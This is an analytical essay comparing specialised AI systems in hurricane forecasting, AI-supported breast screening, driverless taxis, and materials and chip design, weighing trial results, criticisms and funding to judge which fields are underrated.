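The most demanding tests have been on hurricanes, where forecasters care about the track (where the storm goes) and the intensity (how strong its winds get). The table compares DeepMind's hurricane model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. The 2025 results come from the center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), and the 2026 results come from Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

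| Storms | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | Slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead | About level |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | Better from two to five days ahead | The best single model up to two days ahead, then behind the regional hurricane models |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 to 6 September | Errors up to 30 per cent lower at five days | About level |

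The comparison is a tougher test for the model than it looks, because the center's forecasters began using AI models in 2025 and could take its prediction into account before making their own. But a season contains few storms. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only one Atlantic hurricane in 2026, Isaias, which formed too late to be included in the table's 2026 figures. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model did worse than the official forecast on the storm's strength.

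Human forecasters are still useful. The model's track for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, was the most accurate overall but jumped about from one update to the next. The forecasters' official track shifted more steadily, which matters to people deciding whether to evacuate.

Other AI models are much worse at predicting hurricane intensity. The National Hurricane Center measures skill by how much smaller a forecast's error is than that of a simple statistical baseline. Local 10 reports that ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, had essentially negative skill on intensity in 2025. Its coarse grid does not seem to be enough to explain this, since its boxes are about 31 km wide and DeepMind's model does well with boxes of 28 km.

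The training data are a more likely explanation. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its model learned from records of nearly 5,000 storms as well as from global weather. DeepMind adds that it doesn't fully understand how the model does so well on such a coarse grid.

AI weather forecasting still depends on physics models. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that most AI weather models learn from ERA5, an archive that ECMWF made by combining past observations with its physics model. TechSpot quotes NOAA's Kleist as saying that much of the AI models' gain in skill comes from this kind of data.

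AIFS also relies on the physics system for a description of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. When ECMWF upgraded the physics system in May 2026, it had to upgrade AIFS on the same day, because the old version of AIFS did worse with the new starting data. AlphaFold similarly relied on protein structures that biologists had measured.

### Breast screening

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, because both have had randomised trials. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results of the main breast screening trial, held in Sweden, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

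The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Europe. In the other, an AI system first rated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the system. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed within about two years after a clear screening.

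| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to an earlier analysis of the trial. Finding more cancers with less work, and without adding false alarms, is a very good result.

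AI's effect on the number of interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so chance could explain the difference, though ecancer presents the reduction as established. The trial did meet its aim of showing that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20 per cent.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The groups were randomly assigned and almost the same size, so they should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra 76 therefore probably would not have been found within two years without AI.

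Some of these extra cancers must be slow-growing ones that doctors caught early, which is the point of screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, so her treatment was unnecessary. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The next round of screening should help settle this, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI mostly finds them earlier.

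A good result in Sweden may not carry over to every clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. It caught 54 per cent of cancers, compared with 44 per cent for the first radiologist. Both figures are lower than Sweden's partly because the study followed the women for longer. The researchers then ran the system on live cases at 12 sites, and had to reset its threshold for calling a scan suspicious because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

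Breast screening has no huge space of combinations to search, and weather forecasting doesn't have one in the sense that Go does. Both have plenty of data and a clear score, although in screening the full score isn't known for two years. This supports the idea that Hassabis's second and third conditions matter more than his first.

### Driverless cars

Driving also has a clear measure of success, but results come very slowly because serious crashes are rare. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

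Waymo, Alphabet's majority-owned driverless-taxi company, has come closest. In February 2026 it provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar roads.

These are Waymo's own figures, but a study with the insurer Swiss Re reached a similar conclusion. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Cars with a good average record can still fail in odd ways. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Texas.

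Waymo is also an example chosen because it succeeded, and anyone who judged driverless cars by Waymo alone would think the field much easier than it has been. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its driverless-car company, Cruise, and stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Ford and Volkswagen had already closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

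Waymo's technology is no longer clearly separate from general models either. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental system based on Google's Gemini that turns camera images directly into a driving plan. EMMA could handle only a few frames at a time, did not use the cars' laser sensors, and needed a lot of computing power.

Waymo has since described a design in which one part reacts quickly to sensor data and another, which Waymo developed from Gemini, reasons about unusual scenes such as a burning car in the road. So driverless cars are weaker evidence for specialised AI than they were in 2020, although Gemini can't drive a taxi on its own.

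### New materials and chip layouts

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that a system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable. DeepMind compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. A crystal counted as stable if it could not lower its energy by breaking down into other compounds. One of GNoME's neural networks estimated the energy of candidate crystals, a standard physics calculation checked the promising ones, and the results became training data for the next round.

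This seems to meet all of Hassabis's conditions, with a vast number of combinations, a clear score and a good simulator. But in 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the stable structures and found little evidence of any that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium, that are unsuitable for batteries. Many others were small variations on known compounds.

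DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims, and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. That is a fair defence of the stability predictions but a weaker one of the word "discovery", because other people had made the 736 matching materials in the original paper independently of GNoME.

GNoME did well by its own score, which measured stability, but a material needs more than stability to be useful. AlphaFold's score was much closer to what biologists wanted, since an accurate structure is useful in itself. Hassabis's second condition should therefore also require that the score measure something people want.

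A related project led to a similar dispute. In the same week, a team in Berkeley reported that its robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, which the team had chosen with the help of DeepMind's data. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the 41 was a new material. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an automated laboratory could do.

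Google's work on chip design is harder to judge. In 2021 its researchers reported in Nature that reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks on a chip at least as well as human experts, in under six hours. A team at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that older techniques often did better.

Google's Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other chips, and had used far less computing power. They also pointed out that Google had used the method in several generations of its own AI chips. This is good evidence that the method works, but weak evidence that it beats the alternatives. Outsiders can't compare the methods on Google's chips because the designs are secret.

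### Which of them are underrated?

| Field | Attention | Money | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Too low until late 2026 | No clear sign of a shortage | Too low around 2021 |
| Breast screening | Probably too low | Possibly too low for trials | Too high around 2016 |
| Driverless cars | Not too low | Not too low | Too high around 2016 |
| New materials | Too high in 2023 | Not too low | Too high in 2023 |

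Public attention to AI weather models came late. In October 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported that AI hurricane models had "finally hit the mainstream", with stories in the New York Times and on CNN. By then, ECMWF had been using its AI model for almost 20 months. Some coverage came earlier, such as CNN's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman). That headline slightly overrates the model, since the official Atlantic forecasts were at least as good four and five days ahead.

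Breast screening reaches far more people than protein research does, yet the Swedish trial is not widely known. The public doesn't seem hostile to using AI in screening, since cancer scans were a popular use of AI in the British survey.

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, more than twice what Isomorphic has raised in total, at a valuation of $126 billion. Some of the money came from Alphabet, so the round is an imperfect measure of outside opinion, but it shows that investors don't ignore AI just because it isn't a chatbot.

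Two months later ScreenPoint Medical (2026), which makes the system used in the Swedish trial, announced $14 million from existing investors and $2 million in grants. Clairity, another breast-AI company, raised $43 million, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity raises $43M to launch breast AI platform*. Waymo has to pay for cars and depots, while ScreenPoint sells software, so the funding gap between them needn't be a mistake.

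The case for more money in breast screening is strongest for trials, because their results benefit everyone. Charities and the Swedish government paid for the Swedish trial. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England has started a £10 million trial with nearly 700,000 women, or about £14 per woman. If it compared two equal groups and found the same 12 per cent fall in interval cancers at the same rates as the Swedish trial, the uncertainty range would narrow to a fall of roughly 1 to 22 per cent, just enough to show a real reduction.

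In weather forecasting, European public money paid for the ERA5 archive, and Google paid for much of the work of building models. Google gives its hurricane model away, but it may still make money from forecasting, since NOAA has chosen Google Cloud as the main computing provider for its forecasting models.

Investors kept funding materials research after the criticism of GNoME. In 2025 Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead researchers, co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million to build automated laboratories. The plan at least addresses the right weakness, because the laboratories can test whether a predicted material exists and is useful.

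Past expectations of AI have been both too high and too low. In 2021 Martin Schultz and colleagues, who study machine learning and weather, wrote that AI would need several fundamental breakthroughs before it could replace physics-based forecasting models. Two years later GraphCast beat the best of those models, though it still relied on data from them.

In 2016, by contrast, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later, the AI in the Swedish trial still works alongside at least one radiologist, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that England's trial won't remove the need for more radiologists. Also in 2016, the president of the taxi company Lyft predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years, but they didn't.

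Hinton and Lyft's president had seen AI do part of a job well and expected it to do the whole job soon. But radiologists do more than read scans, and a taxi has to cope with school buses as well as empty roads. Schultz and colleagues made nearly the opposite mistake when they thought a forecasting system would need built-in physics. Forty years of good records turned out to be enough for most purposes.
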